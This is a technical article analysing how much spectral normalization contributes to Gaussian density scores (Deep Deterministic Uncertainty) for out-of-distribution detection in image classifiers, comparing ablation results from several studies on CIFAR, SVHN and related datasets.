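# How much spectral normalization improves Gaussian density scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

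## The Gaussian density score and what the ablations compare

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source from a model's training data. Image classifiers need it because they assign every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained to sort small photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will still produce ten probabilities, summing to one, when the photograph shows a house number. One remedy keeps the classifier's answer unchanged and adds a novelty score, which measures how closely the network's internal features for a picture resemble its features for the training pictures. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the best-known method of this kind, combines a simple Gaussian score with spectral normalization (SN), a constraint on training. Since 2021, a series of experiments has tried to measure how much SN contributes.

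### Why class probabilities are not enough

A classifier's last layer assigns each class a number, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The usual measure of the classifier's uncertainty is softmax entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. It works well for a handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, but it is less reliable for inputs that resemble nothing in the training set.

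Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, attribute the problem to how the last layer computes its outputs. Each class's output is an inner product between the features and a weight vector, so confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundaries between classes, not its distance from the training data. If a straight boundary separates two clusters of points, a point can move away from the boundary and both clusters at once while confidence keeps rising. In the paper's two-dimensional demonstrations, even deep ensembles (several separately trained networks with averaged outputs) gave low uncertainty to a third cluster that was absent from training and far from both classes.

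*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) adds that the softmax entropy of an unfamiliar input can be high or low depending on the training run. The argument uses an ensemble, where the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the members' average entropy plus a term for their disagreement. If two inputs have the same total but one produces more disagreement, that input must have a lower average member entropy, so at least one member gives it lower entropy than the other input. Disagreement marks unfamiliar inputs, so someone who trains a single network may happen to get a member that gives the unfamiliar input the lower entropy.

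Researchers usually compare novelty scores by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input is scored as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so chance is 50%. Mukhoti and colleagues made Dirty-MNIST by adding deliberately ambiguous digits to a set of handwritten ones. Across three architectures, softmax entropy reached an AUROC of only 83% to 84% at distinguishing Dirty-MNIST from pictures of clothing.

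Most of the experiments use the same few image sets. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size in a hundred other classes. SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN is "far" OOD, since digits look nothing like animals or vehicles. CIFAR-100 is "near" OOD because it includes buses and pickup trucks, which a person could easily label as CIFAR-10 cars or trucks. Liu and colleagues accordingly treat SVHN as the standard test and CIFAR-100 as the difficult one. Mukhoti and colleagues' results fit this ranking. With a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a common residual network, they measured an AUROC for plain softmax entropy of 94.44% on SVHN, 89.39% on CIFAR-100 and 88.42% on Tiny-ImageNet. Small differences matter when scores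 are this close to 100%, because going from 94% to 97% halves the number of wrongly ordered pairs.

### How DDU computes the score

DDU computes its novelty score after training has finished. One pass through the training set yields a feature vector $z = f(x)$ for every image, namely the output of the network's last convolutional layer, typically several hundred numbers long. For each class $y$ with $N_y$ of the $N$ training images, one then takes the mean of the vectors, their covariance and the class frequency:

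$$\mu_y = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{i \in y} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_y = \frac{1}{N_y - 1}\sum_{i \in y}(z_i-\mu_y)(z_i-\mu_y)^\top, \qquad q(y) = \frac{N_y}{N}$$

These define one Gaussian per class, $q(z \mid y)$, and the density of any new feature vector is their weighted sum:

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\, q(y)$$

The Gaussian density score is $\log q(z)$, and a low value marks the input as unfamiliar. The procedure is called Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). Some papers call the result a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), but it needs none of the iterative fitting that mixture models usually require, because the labels already determine which Gaussian each training image belongs to. A yes-or-no decision also needs a threshold, which Mukhoti and colleagues set from the densities of the training images, so no stage uses OOD images. DDU uses the softmax entropy only when the density is high, to separate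 clear images from ambiguous ones.

Written out for one class in $d$ dimensions, the log density is

$$\log q(z \mid y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(z-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1} (z-\mu_y) + \log\det\Sigma_y + d\log 2\pi\right]$$

The first term in the bracket is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class mean. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the class's spread in that direction.

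Suppose a single class has two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 0.01. The point (2, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $2^2/1 = 4$. The point (0, 0.5) is only a quarter as far away in ordinary distance, but it is five standard deviations out, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$. Its density is about 36,000 times lower than that of the first point. The score therefore depends most on directions in which the training features hardly vary, where a small deviation can outweigh a large one elsewhere.

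Real networks have many such directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, rewrote the squared distance as a sum $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features along the $i$-th principal direction and $y_i$ is the input's deviation along it. They then scored inputs with separate parts of this sum, using an ordinary ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features and SVHN as the OOD set. The nine directions of largest variance gave an AUROC of 88.09%, and the remaining 503 gave 94.05%, slightly above the full sum's 93.92%. Classification depended mainly on the first nine directions. A simple classifier using only those reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached 20.5%.

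This result comes from one architecture and one easy dataset pair, with a single covariance matrix for all classes. In this network, the score detects unfamiliar inputs mostly through directions that hardly affect accuracy, so a change to the training procedure, such as adding SN, could shift the score considerably without changing accuracy.

The choice between one shared covariance matrix and a separate one per class depends partly on how many training images each class has. With 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100, the estimated covariance over 512 features has zero variance in some directions, so it cannot be inverted without some correction. Pooling all classes is therefore common, and *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains it as a way to avoid numerical problems from too few examples. DDU nevertheless uses separate matrices. In the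 CVPR 2023 version of *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, the shared matrix did better only when SVHN was the OOD set, and separate matrices gave significantly higher AUROC in every other case.

### What spectral normalization does to the weights

Everything so far applies to any trained classifier, but SN acts during training. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to stabilise one of the two competing networks in an image generator.

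A layer's weight matrix $W$ stretches some input directions more than others. Its largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Computing it exactly at every training step would be slow, so SN estimates it by power iteration. Each layer keeps a vector $u$ in memory, and a training step updates it like this:

1. Multiply $u$ by $W^\top$ and rescale the result to length one. Call it $v$.
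2. Multiply $v$ by $W$ and rescale to length one. This is the new $u$.
3. Take $s = u^\top W v$ as the estimate of the largest singular value.
4. Replace $W$ by $W \cdot \min(1, c/s)$, where $c$ is the chosen SN coefficient.

Repeated multiplication magnifies the most-stretched direction relative to the others, so $u$ and $v$ settle on it. *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021) explains that one round per training step is enough because the weights change only slightly between steps and the old vectors remain nearly right. The fourth step is the rule that Liu and colleagues use, which leaves a layer unchanged if it is already below the cap. In the original rule, Miyato and colleagues always divide by $s$, which sets every layer's largest singular value to one.

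Suppose a layer has singular values 6, 2 and 0.5, and $c = 3$. SN halves the whole matrix, and the singular values become 3, 1 and 0.25. The largest now respects the cap, but the smallest has shrunk too, so the layer compresses its weakest direction more than before. SN limits stretching and does nothing by itself against shrinking. (Orthonormal regularization, which Miyato and colleagues discuss as an alternative, pushes all the singular values towards one and so works on both ends.)

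The experimenter has to choose the coefficient. Liu and colleagues want it adjustable because other parts of a network, such as dropout and batch normalization, also rescale the signal. Mukhoti and colleagues chose 3 by cross-validation in their Dirty-MNIST experiment. They used an exact algorithm only for the 1×1 convolutions and an approximate one for the 3×3 convolutions, so the cap on a real network is somewhat less exact than the matrix example suggests.

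### Feature collapse and residual connections

Such a constraint is meant to prevent feature collapse. A density score depends on an input only through its features. If a network maps a house number and a truck to the same $z$, then $q(z)$ is the same for both, and no refinement of the Gaussians can tell them apart. Ordinary training does not prevent this. It lowers the loss by finding features that separate the ten classes, and the network may discard anything irrelevant to that, including the details that distinguish a house number from a truck.

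Residual connections work against collapse. A residual block computes $x + g(x)$, adding its input to the output of its own layers, so a difference between two inputs can pass through even where $g$ is flat, unless $g$ cancels it. SN can prevent this cancellation, because a $g$ that stretches every difference by a factor below one can never cancel one completely. The distance argument for DDU is that residual connections and SN together make the feature map approximately bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it neither shrinks nor stretches distances by more than fixed factors.

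DDU also makes two small changes to the residual block. Where a standard ResNet reduces the image's resolution, the shortcut path uses only the top-left pixel of every 2×2 patch. Mukhoti and colleagues add average pooling there so that the path uses all four pixels. They also replace the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that multiplies them by 0.01. Both changes preserve more of the input, and both are separate from SN.

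### From Lee and colleagues to DDU

Gaussian scores on classifier features are older than DDU, and they began without any constraint on the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took already trained networks and fitted one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance matrix. Their justification was an analogy. If classes really are Gaussian with equal covariances, the quadratic terms cancel when one computes class probabilities, and what remains has exactly the form of a softmax layer; so perhaps the features of a softmax network are roughly Gaussian too. (The implication does not run backwards, and Kamoi and Kobayashi call the equal-covariance assumption unreasonable, though they agree that the score works.)

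For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the bare score reached an AUROC of 93.92%, against 89.88% for the largest softmax probability. Lee and colleagues then added two steps. The first shifts each test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. The second combines scores from several layers of the network. Either step alone raised the AUROC to about 98.3%, and both together raised it to 99.14%. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the bare score detected 54.51% of the SVHN images and the full method detected 96.42%.

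However, Lee and colleagues tuned the aids' settings on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the OOD set being tested. A deployed system would rarely have those OOD images. When the researchers tuned on artificially perturbed familiar images instead, the method still performed well in most cases, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on SVHN fell from 98.4% to 84.4%.

Liu and colleagues introduced SN to this line of work in 2020 with the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP). SNGP applies SN to the residual blocks and replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features. Mukhoti and colleagues simplified this approach in 2021 with DDU. They concluded that the special output layer was unnecessary once the features were well structured, so they kept SN and the residual connections, returned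 to an ordinary softmax layer, and fitted Gaussians afterwards. They did not need to nudge the images, combine layers or tune on OOD images. They say Lee and colleagues needed all three because the earlier work put no constraint on the feature space.

The 2023 CVPR version of DDU keeps the method and adds, among other things, the comparison of covariance matrices and a test on image segmentation. Some of its figures differ from those in the 2021 preprint, so it matters which version a later paper cites. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to be hard to recognise as OOD, DDU's AUROC is 59.44% in the preprint and 71.29% in the CVPR version.

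### The comparison that isolates spectral normalization

Mukhoti and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but comparing their results with those of Lee and colleagues can't test it, because the two methods differ in architecture, covariance matrices and the residual block as well as in SN. Testing it requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a method and leaves everything else in place.

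The SN ablation uses two networks with the same architecture and training data, one trained with SN and one without. Each network needs its own class Gaussians, because two training runs never produce the same features. The ablation then compares the AUROC of both scores on the same OOD images. Both setups must also use the same pooling in the shortcuts, the same activation functions and the same kind of covariance matrix, or the difference in AUROC will include the effects of those choices. Retraining with a new random seed also changes the AUROC, so Mukhoti and colleagues averaged their CIFAR ablations over 25 runs.

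They ran this comparison on Wide-ResNet-28-10 and VGG-16, an older convolutional network without residual connections, and scored each network by both softmax entropy and Gaussian density. Softmax entropy is a useful control. If SN improves only the Gaussian score, a change in the geometry of the features is a plausible cause. If both scores improve by similar amounts, SN may simply have produced a better-trained classifier, which would leave less of the improvement for the distance argument to explain.

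## The case that residual connections or ordinary training are enough

According to the distance argument, SN is needed to stop a residual block's own layers from cancelling the differences that its residual connection carries forward. This is still the usual explanation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, and *probly* (2026), which presents a software library, both say that SNGP uses SN to help preserve distances. One of two rival explanations is that residual connections preserve enough of the differences without SN. The other is that the Gaussian density score depends on how training arranges the features, and that SN is just one of many settings that affect the arrangement.

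### Why a residual connection might be enough

Suppose two inputs differ by a vector $\delta$ when they enter a residual block, and let $\Delta = g(x_1) - g(x_2)$ be the difference that the block's own layers produce. After the block, the squared distance between them is

$$\|\delta + \Delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta \cdot \Delta$$

The two inputs collapse to the same point only if $\Delta = -\delta$, which requires $g$ to produce a difference of the same length in exactly the opposite direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a $\Delta$ unrelated to $\delta$ will be nearly at right angles to it, so the last term is close to zero and the distance grows. If both vectors have length 1, it grows from 1 to about 1.41. On this view, cancellation is already unlikely without SN, although a strict enough SN coefficient makes it impossible.

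Training shapes $g$, so it is not random, and a classifier benefits from discarding irrelevant detail. However, the loss rewards $g$ only for cancelling differences among the training images. CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, so a network trained on it would erase the difference between a house number and a truck only as a side effect. This is possible, because a network that learns to ignore the background behind trucks may also ignore similar detail in other pictures.

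The identity path also discards information where a network reduces the image's resolution. DDU's average pooling turns the 2×2 patches (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) into the same value, 0.5, so the shortcut loses the difference between them with or without SN. Residual connections therefore make collapse less likely but don't rule it out.

The definitions also support this explanation. Feature collapse is a failure of sensitivity, the lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition, whereas SN directly controls smoothness, the upper bound. Mukhoti and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe their residual network without SN as a test of "sensitivity alone".

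### Two conflicting statements about DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues write in the main text of the preprint that their ablations further validate "the importance of having the bi-Lipschitz constraint (spectral normalisation) on the model". In an appendix, under the heading "Sensitivity creates a bigger difference than smoothness", they call the difference that spectral normalization makes to the Wide-ResNet's Gaussian density score "minimal" and suggest that "it might be the residual connections" that make the network better at detection.

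The two statements rest on different comparisons. For the main text, Mukhoti and colleagues tested a VGG-16 with neither residual connections nor SN and a Wide-ResNet with both, comparing each with an ensemble of its own architecture. The two models differ in at least two ways, so this comparison cannot show that SN in particular was responsible. Their demonstrations on Dirty-MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset have the same problem. For the appendix, they compared Wide-ResNets with and without SN, which is better evidence about SN, although "minimal" is a judgement about AUROCs that are mostly above 90%, where small differences can matter.

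Mukhoti and colleagues qualify both statements. Right after the claim in the main text, they add that residual connections already make a network sensitive to its input and may contribute to the good results. In the appendix, just before the paragraph on sensitivity, they maintain that density scores need both sensitivity and smoothness. For the CVPR version, they replaced "the bi-Lipschitz constraint (spectral normalisation)" with "a regularized feature space", which no longer singles out SN.

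In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) argue that residual connections alone are often enough to prevent feature collapse. Their method freezes a trained network and replaces its last layer with an ensemble of linear layers, which are trained to make different predictions on images from other datasets or on scrambled training images. Feature collapse would be a serious problem for this method because no new last layer can recover a difference that the frozen features have lost. Steger and colleagues acknowledge that most pretrained networks lack SN, but they saw little difference between ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with and without it. They conclude that post-hoc methods are justified on residual networks trained without SN.

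DDU's Gaussian fit is also post-hoc. If Steger and colleagues' conclusion extends to it, anyone could fit Gaussians to an ordinary pretrained ResNet and skip the retraining. The conclusion may not extend that far, because they based it on their own ensemble, which learns from extra images that a Gaussian fit never uses. However, they did include DDU in the same comparison.

There is also some evidence that residual connections can hurt. In *Understanding Human Activity with Uncertainty Measure for Novelty in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024), adding ordinary residual connections to an action-recognition network brought one OOD dataset closer to the familiar data, though it moved noisy copies of the familiar data further away. The network and data are very different from those in image classification, but the result fits a general limitation of residual connections, which is that they also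 preserve differences between images of the same class. These differences widen the spread by which a Gaussian density score scales distances.

### Why ordinary training might be enough

The training explanation begins with this dependence on spread. In the earlier two-feature example, the point (0, 0.5) had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25 because the second feature's variance was only 0.01. If another layer multiplied that feature by ten, the deviation would become 5 and the variance 1, so the squared distance would still be 25. More generally, any invertible linear map $z' = Az$ changes the covariances to $A\Sigma_y A^\top$ but leaves all Mahalanobis distances the same. Every log density shifts by the same constant, $-\log|\det A|$, so AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

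A linear layer could therefore shrink some distances a thousandfold without affecting detection. In practice, rounding errors and corrections to the covariance matrices limit how much it can shrink them, and this guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear layers. Detection depends on how far an unfamiliar input deviates relative to the spread of the training features, and that spread depends on training.

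Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If $w_k$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $k$ and $p_k$ is that class's predicted probability, the gradient of the loss for an image of class $y$ with respect to its features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sum_k p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

Training moves an image's features towards the correct class's weight vector and away from those of competing classes, so images of the same class are pushed in similar directions. The push weakens as the classifier grows more confident but never stops, because the softmax never gives a wrong class a probability of exactly zero. Compact class clusters can therefore form without spectral normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues saw such grouping in a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Pixels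 of the same class, even those far apart in the image, had much closer features than pixels of different classes.

With ten classes, the vectors $w_k - w_y$ span at most nine directions. In the remaining directions of a 512-dimensional feature space, the loss has zero gradient with respect to the features. How widely the features spread in those directions depends more on the earlier layers and on choices such as weight decay, data augmentation and the number of training epochs. Kamoi and Kobayashi found in one network that the Gaussian density score relies mostly on such directions, so these choices could affect the score strongly.

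Penalties on spectral norms began as a choice of this kind. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a term to the training loss that penalises each layer's largest singular value, $\sigma(W^\ell)$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \sigma(W^\ell)^2$$

They wanted to improve accuracy on new images from the same source, not OOD detection. They reasoned that a network can amplify a small change in its input by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms, so reducing these norms makes its predictions more stable. Miyato and other colleagues introduced SN the following year.

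Yoshida and Miyato compare their spectral penalty with weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared singular values. If a training step is strong enough to reduce the largest singular value by 10%, weight decay changes the earlier matrix's values from 6, 2 and 0.5 to 5.4, 1.8 and 0.45, whereas the spectral penalty changes them to 5.4, 2 and 0.5. Yoshida and Miyato consider this an advantage of their penalty, because shrinking every direction may destroy information about the input. But SN rescales the whole matrix, so in this respect it is more like weight decay than the spectral penalty is.

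Batch normalization gives another reason to doubt that SN works by limiting how much the network stretches distances. It divides each feature by its standard deviation over the current batch of images. Where it directly follows a convolution, halving the convolution's weights leaves the result practically unchanged, so SN cannot limit stretching there. At most, SN alters training there, since a step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. SN can still limit stretching at convolutions that batch normalization doesn't directly follow, which many networks also have.

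Other changes to training may affect feature collapse. Steger and colleagues point to CutMix, which augments the training data by combining parts of different images. A network that only has to distinguish 0 from 1 can succeed by checking for a straight line, which leaves it poorly equipped to recognise a 7 as unfamiliar. Joining the top of a 0 to the bottom of a 1 produces something like a 7, and training on such images forces the network to learn more detailed features. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026), a little-known preprint, combines SN with a penalty that pushes the features' means towards zero and their variances towards one. Shifting and rescaling the features in this way after training would not change a full-covariance Gaussian score, so the penalty can improve such a score only by changing what the network learns.

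The length of training may matter too. Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ordinary CIFAR networks for 350 epochs. If SN changes how quickly clusters form, networks with and without it will be at different stages after the same number of epochs.

The weakness of the training explanation is that it is compatible with a gain, a loss or no change from SN. Tighter clusters should make unfamiliar inputs stand out more, because the same deviation is larger compared with the spread. But a network may also tighten its clusters by discarding detail, which makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Experimenters can test the explanation by replacing SN with another regularizer. If the explanation is right, a well-tuned substitute should produce a similar gain.

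*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) describes an experiment that measures directly whether SN helps preserve distances. It covers eight neural-network methods, but not DDU. The experiment retunes the other settings when it adds SN, then uses 20,000 random pairs of inputs to check how well nearby inputs keep their relative distances in the features. If SN improved the uncertainty estimates without preserving distances better, that would suggest it helps through regularization.

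### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations could be partly right, and no single ablation separates them. If SN clearly improves the Gaussian density score of a residual network, residual connections alone are not enough, but the improvement could come from preserved distances or from a change in training. Testing SN on networks without residual connections helps to distinguish these two, because such networks have no identity path for SN to protect. A clear gain there would favour the training explanation.

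The guarantee against cancellation requires a total stretch below one, but Mukhoti and colleagues chose an SN coefficient of 3, and *probly* uses 6 for SNGP. SN may still approximately preserve distances at these values, but this effect should weaken as the coefficient rises. The table also includes the softmax-entropy control.

| Change or comparison | SN preserves distances | Residual connections are enough | Training effects explain the gain |
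|---|---|---|---|
| SN added to a residual network | Clear gain in the Gaussian density score, along with better-preserved distances | Little or no gain | Gain or loss, depending on the other training settings |
| SN added to a network without residual connections | Little gain, because SN does not prevent shrinking | Little gain; the score stays below that of a comparable residual network | A gain is possible, since the effect does not need an identity path |
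| Stronger or weaker $c$ | Larger gain with a smaller $c$, until accuracy suffers; a very loose cap has little effect | Little change | Best value depends on weight decay, training length and other settings |
| Another regularizer in place of SN | Little gain unless it also preserves distances | Little change | Similar gain after tuning |
| Scores that do not use feature density | Little gain for softmax entropy; possible gain for other distance-based scores | Little change from SN | Softmax entropy may improve as well |

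## What changes when spectral normalization is switched on in a residual network

If the distance argument is right, a residual network trained with SN should have a clearly better Gaussian density score than one trained without it. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on Wide-ResNet-28-10s, training 25 networks per setting on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They published this ablation with the preprint and again in the supplement to the 2023 CVPR version. In 2024, Steger and colleagues made the same comparison on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting and two SN coefficients. They used three additional OOD sets: Places365 (photographs of scenes), Texture (pictures of surface patterns) and FakeData (random noise).

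### The measured differences

The table gives the AUROC of the Gaussian density score as a percentage. For Steger and colleagues, "with SN" means a coefficient of 3, and the last two columns use a looser cap of 7. Mukhoti and colleagues report a coefficient of 3 for their Dirty-MNIST networks but no separate value for their CIFAR networks.

| Study and network | Trained on | OOD set | Without SN | With SN | Change | c = 7 | Change |
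|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.08 | 97.86 | +1.78 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.94 | 91.34 | +0.40 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.62 | 91.07 | +0.45 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.54 | 87.53 | −0.01 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 78.13 | 83.13 | +5.00 | – | – |
| Steger and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.61 | 94.59 | +0.98 | 94.81 | +1.20 |
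| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.96 | 89.03 | +0.07 | 88.96 | 0.00 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 89.23 | 89.23 | 0.00 | 89.23 | 0.00 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 90.70 | 90.66 | −0.04 | 90.58 | −0.12 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Texture | 95.62 | 95.56 | −0.06 | 95.68 | +0.06 |
| | CIFAR-10 | FakeData | 99.99 | 99.99 | 0.00 | 99.98 | −0.01 |

The effect of SN on this score varies by dataset, though Mukhoti and colleagues call it "minimal" without saying which dataset they mean. That description is accurate for a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet as the OOD set, where SN reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs by only 4% to 5%. It is inaccurate for SVHN, where that share falls by nearly half, from 3.92% to 2.14%. It is even less accurate for Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, where SN raises the AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet by five points. The density score is 3.40 points worse than the softmax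 entropy of the same networks without SN, but 0.56 points better with it.

SN barely changed how accurately the CIFAR-10 networks classify. The Wide-ResNets reached an accuracy of 95.98% without SN and 95.97% with it. When Mukhoti and colleagues used the fitted Gaussians as a classifier, accuracy was 95.86% without SN and 95.88% with it. SN must therefore have changed some aspect of the features that matters for density but not for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi's result makes this plausible, since the directions that contributed most to detection in their network were almost useless for telling the classes apart.

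### Whether chance could explain the differences

Mukhoti and colleagues attach a ± value to every average but do not explain it. It could be the standard deviation across the 25 runs, which measures how much individual runs vary, or the standard error of the average, which would be five times smaller. Steger and colleagues trained the same architecture with SN on the same two datasets and reported standard deviations over ten runs, which helps to decide between the two.

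Mukhoti and colleagues' ± values are very probably standard errors. For accuracy on CIFAR-10, the other group's standard deviation is 0.13. Dividing by five gives an expected standard error of 0.026, close to Mukhoti and colleagues' ± value of 0.03. For the softmax-entropy AUROC of CIFAR-10 networks on Tiny-ImageNet, the standard deviation is 0.26, which gives an expected standard error of 0.052, against a ± value of 0.06. Across all seven accuracies and softmax-entropy AUROCs that both groups report, the ± values are within a factor of two of the expected standard errors, but would be three to ten times too small as standard deviations.

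If so, the SVHN gain for CIFAR-10 networks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.19^2} \approx 0.31$$

and a gain of 1.78 is almost six times that. The gains on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are eight and six standard errors from zero, and the five-point gain is 50. (If the ± values are standard deviations after all, the evidence is stronger still.) Random seeds therefore don't explain these four gains, though another systematic difference between the two groups of networks could. The fifth result is less informative than it looks. The two averages for SVHN under CIFAR-100 training differ by only 0.01, but the standard error of that difference is 0.87, so the data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 1.7 points in either direction.

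The benefit is also less certain for someone who trains one network than an average over 25 runs suggests. Under the same reading, the SVHN scores of single Wide-ResNets have a standard deviation of about 1.25 without SN and 0.95 with it. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen network with SN beats one without it about 87% of the time on SVHN, 94% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on Tiny-ImageNet.

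Steger and colleagues give no error bars in their SN comparison, so its noise must be estimated from other experiments. With five runs per setting, the standard error of a difference is about 0.63 times the standard deviation of a single run. Their ten Wide-ResNets had a standard deviation of 0.37 for the density score on SVHN, which would put the gain of 0.98 more than four standard errors from zero. But Mukhoti and colleagues' ResNet-50s, whose AUROC on SVHN is much closer to that of the ResNet-18s, had a standard deviation of about 1.75, which would put the gain less than one standard error from zero. The ResNet-18 comparison alone therefore can't establish a benefit on SVHN, although the Wide-ResNet result is in the same direction.

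Noise also makes the near-zero differences uncertain. The ten Wide-ResNets' scores on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.46, which implies a standard error of about 0.29 when comparing five runs with five, so such a comparison could easily miss a gain of 0.4 points. Mukhoti and colleagues' networks varied less on this set, and using their figures would make the two results harder to reconcile. Steger and colleagues' measurements rule out a large benefit on these images, but perhaps not one as small as the benefit in the Wide-ResNets.

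### A looser cap

Steger and colleagues found a slightly larger gain on SVHN with a spectral normalization (SN) coefficient of 7 than with 3, and little change on the other OOD sets with either. If SN improved detection by limiting how much each layer stretches distances, the coefficient of 3 should have helped more, because it sets a tighter limit.

A cap of 7 may have had no effect, because a network whose layers all stay below it would train exactly as it would without SN. Steger and colleagues' results for ensembles of five networks suggest that the effect was small. On five of the six OOD sets, ensembles with a cap of 7 scored within 0.1 points of ensembles without SN. With a cap of 3, the ensembles' AUROC on SVHN rose by 0.96 points.

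With a coefficient of 7, the density score's gain on SVHN was 1.20. If the cap was practically inactive, either most of that gain was chance, or density scores respond to slight changes in the features that don't affect ensemble disagreement. If it was chance, the gain of 0.98 with a coefficient of 3 could be chance too. Recording the largest singular value of every layer would show whether either cap took effect. A comparison at coefficients of 1 or below would also test the distance argument more strongly, because limits on individual layers begin to offer some guarantee against cancellation in that range.

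### Near and far OOD images

On CIFAR-10, both groups found the largest gain on SVHN, the standard far OOD set, and little or nothing on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The distance argument could explain this difference. An SVHN house number differs from every training image in many pixels, so a network that preserves distances should keep it away from the training features. A CIFAR-100 bus resembles a CIFAR-10 truck in both pixels and content, so the same network should keep their features close together.

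The other far sets do not fit this explanation. Steger and colleagues also class Places365, Texture and FakeData as far OOD, and none of them improved. FakeData had almost no room to improve, since the density score already reached 99.99% without SN. But Texture started at 95.62% and Places365 at 90.70%, so both had room for a gain like the one on SVHN. The improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from SVHN alone, where results are also unusually noisy. Across their ten Wide-ResNets, the softmax entropy AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.54 on SVHN and 0.26 on each of the two near sets.

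The pattern reverses for CIFAR-100 networks, where detection of SVHN does not change and detection of Tiny-ImageNet improves by five points. No single rule about near and far images explains the results for both training sets, so either SN or something else in the comparison acts differently on the two datasets.

### The gain from density and the gain from SN

The ablation also separates the gain due to the Gaussian density score from the gain due to SN. The next table starts with the softmax entropy of Mukhoti and colleagues' networks without SN, switches to the density score of the same networks, and then adds SN.

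| Trained on | OOD set | Softmax entropy, no SN | Switch to density | Add SN | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.44 | +1.64 | +1.78 | 97.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.39 | +1.55 | +0.40 | 91.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 88.42 | +2.20 | +0.45 | 91.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.42 | +10.12 | −0.01 | 87.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.53 | −3.40 | +5.00 | 83.13 |

For CIFAR-10 networks, about four fifths of the improvement on the two near sets comes from the change of score, which requires no retraining. On SVHN, the two steps contribute about equally. In the CIFAR-100 networks, one step accounts for the whole improvement in each case, but it is a different step for each OOD set. (The split depends on the order, because SN also changes softmax entropy, by almost eight points for SVHN under CIFAR-100 training.)

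Steger and colleagues' ResNet-18s show the same imbalance on most sets. Without SN, switching from softmax entropy to density raised the AUROC by 0.57 points on CIFAR-100, 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, 1.61 on Places365 and more than five on Texture and FakeData. Adding SN then raised the AUROC on these sets by at most 0.07 points. SVHN was again the exception. The switch to density lowered its AUROC by 0.90 points, and SN then recovered the loss.

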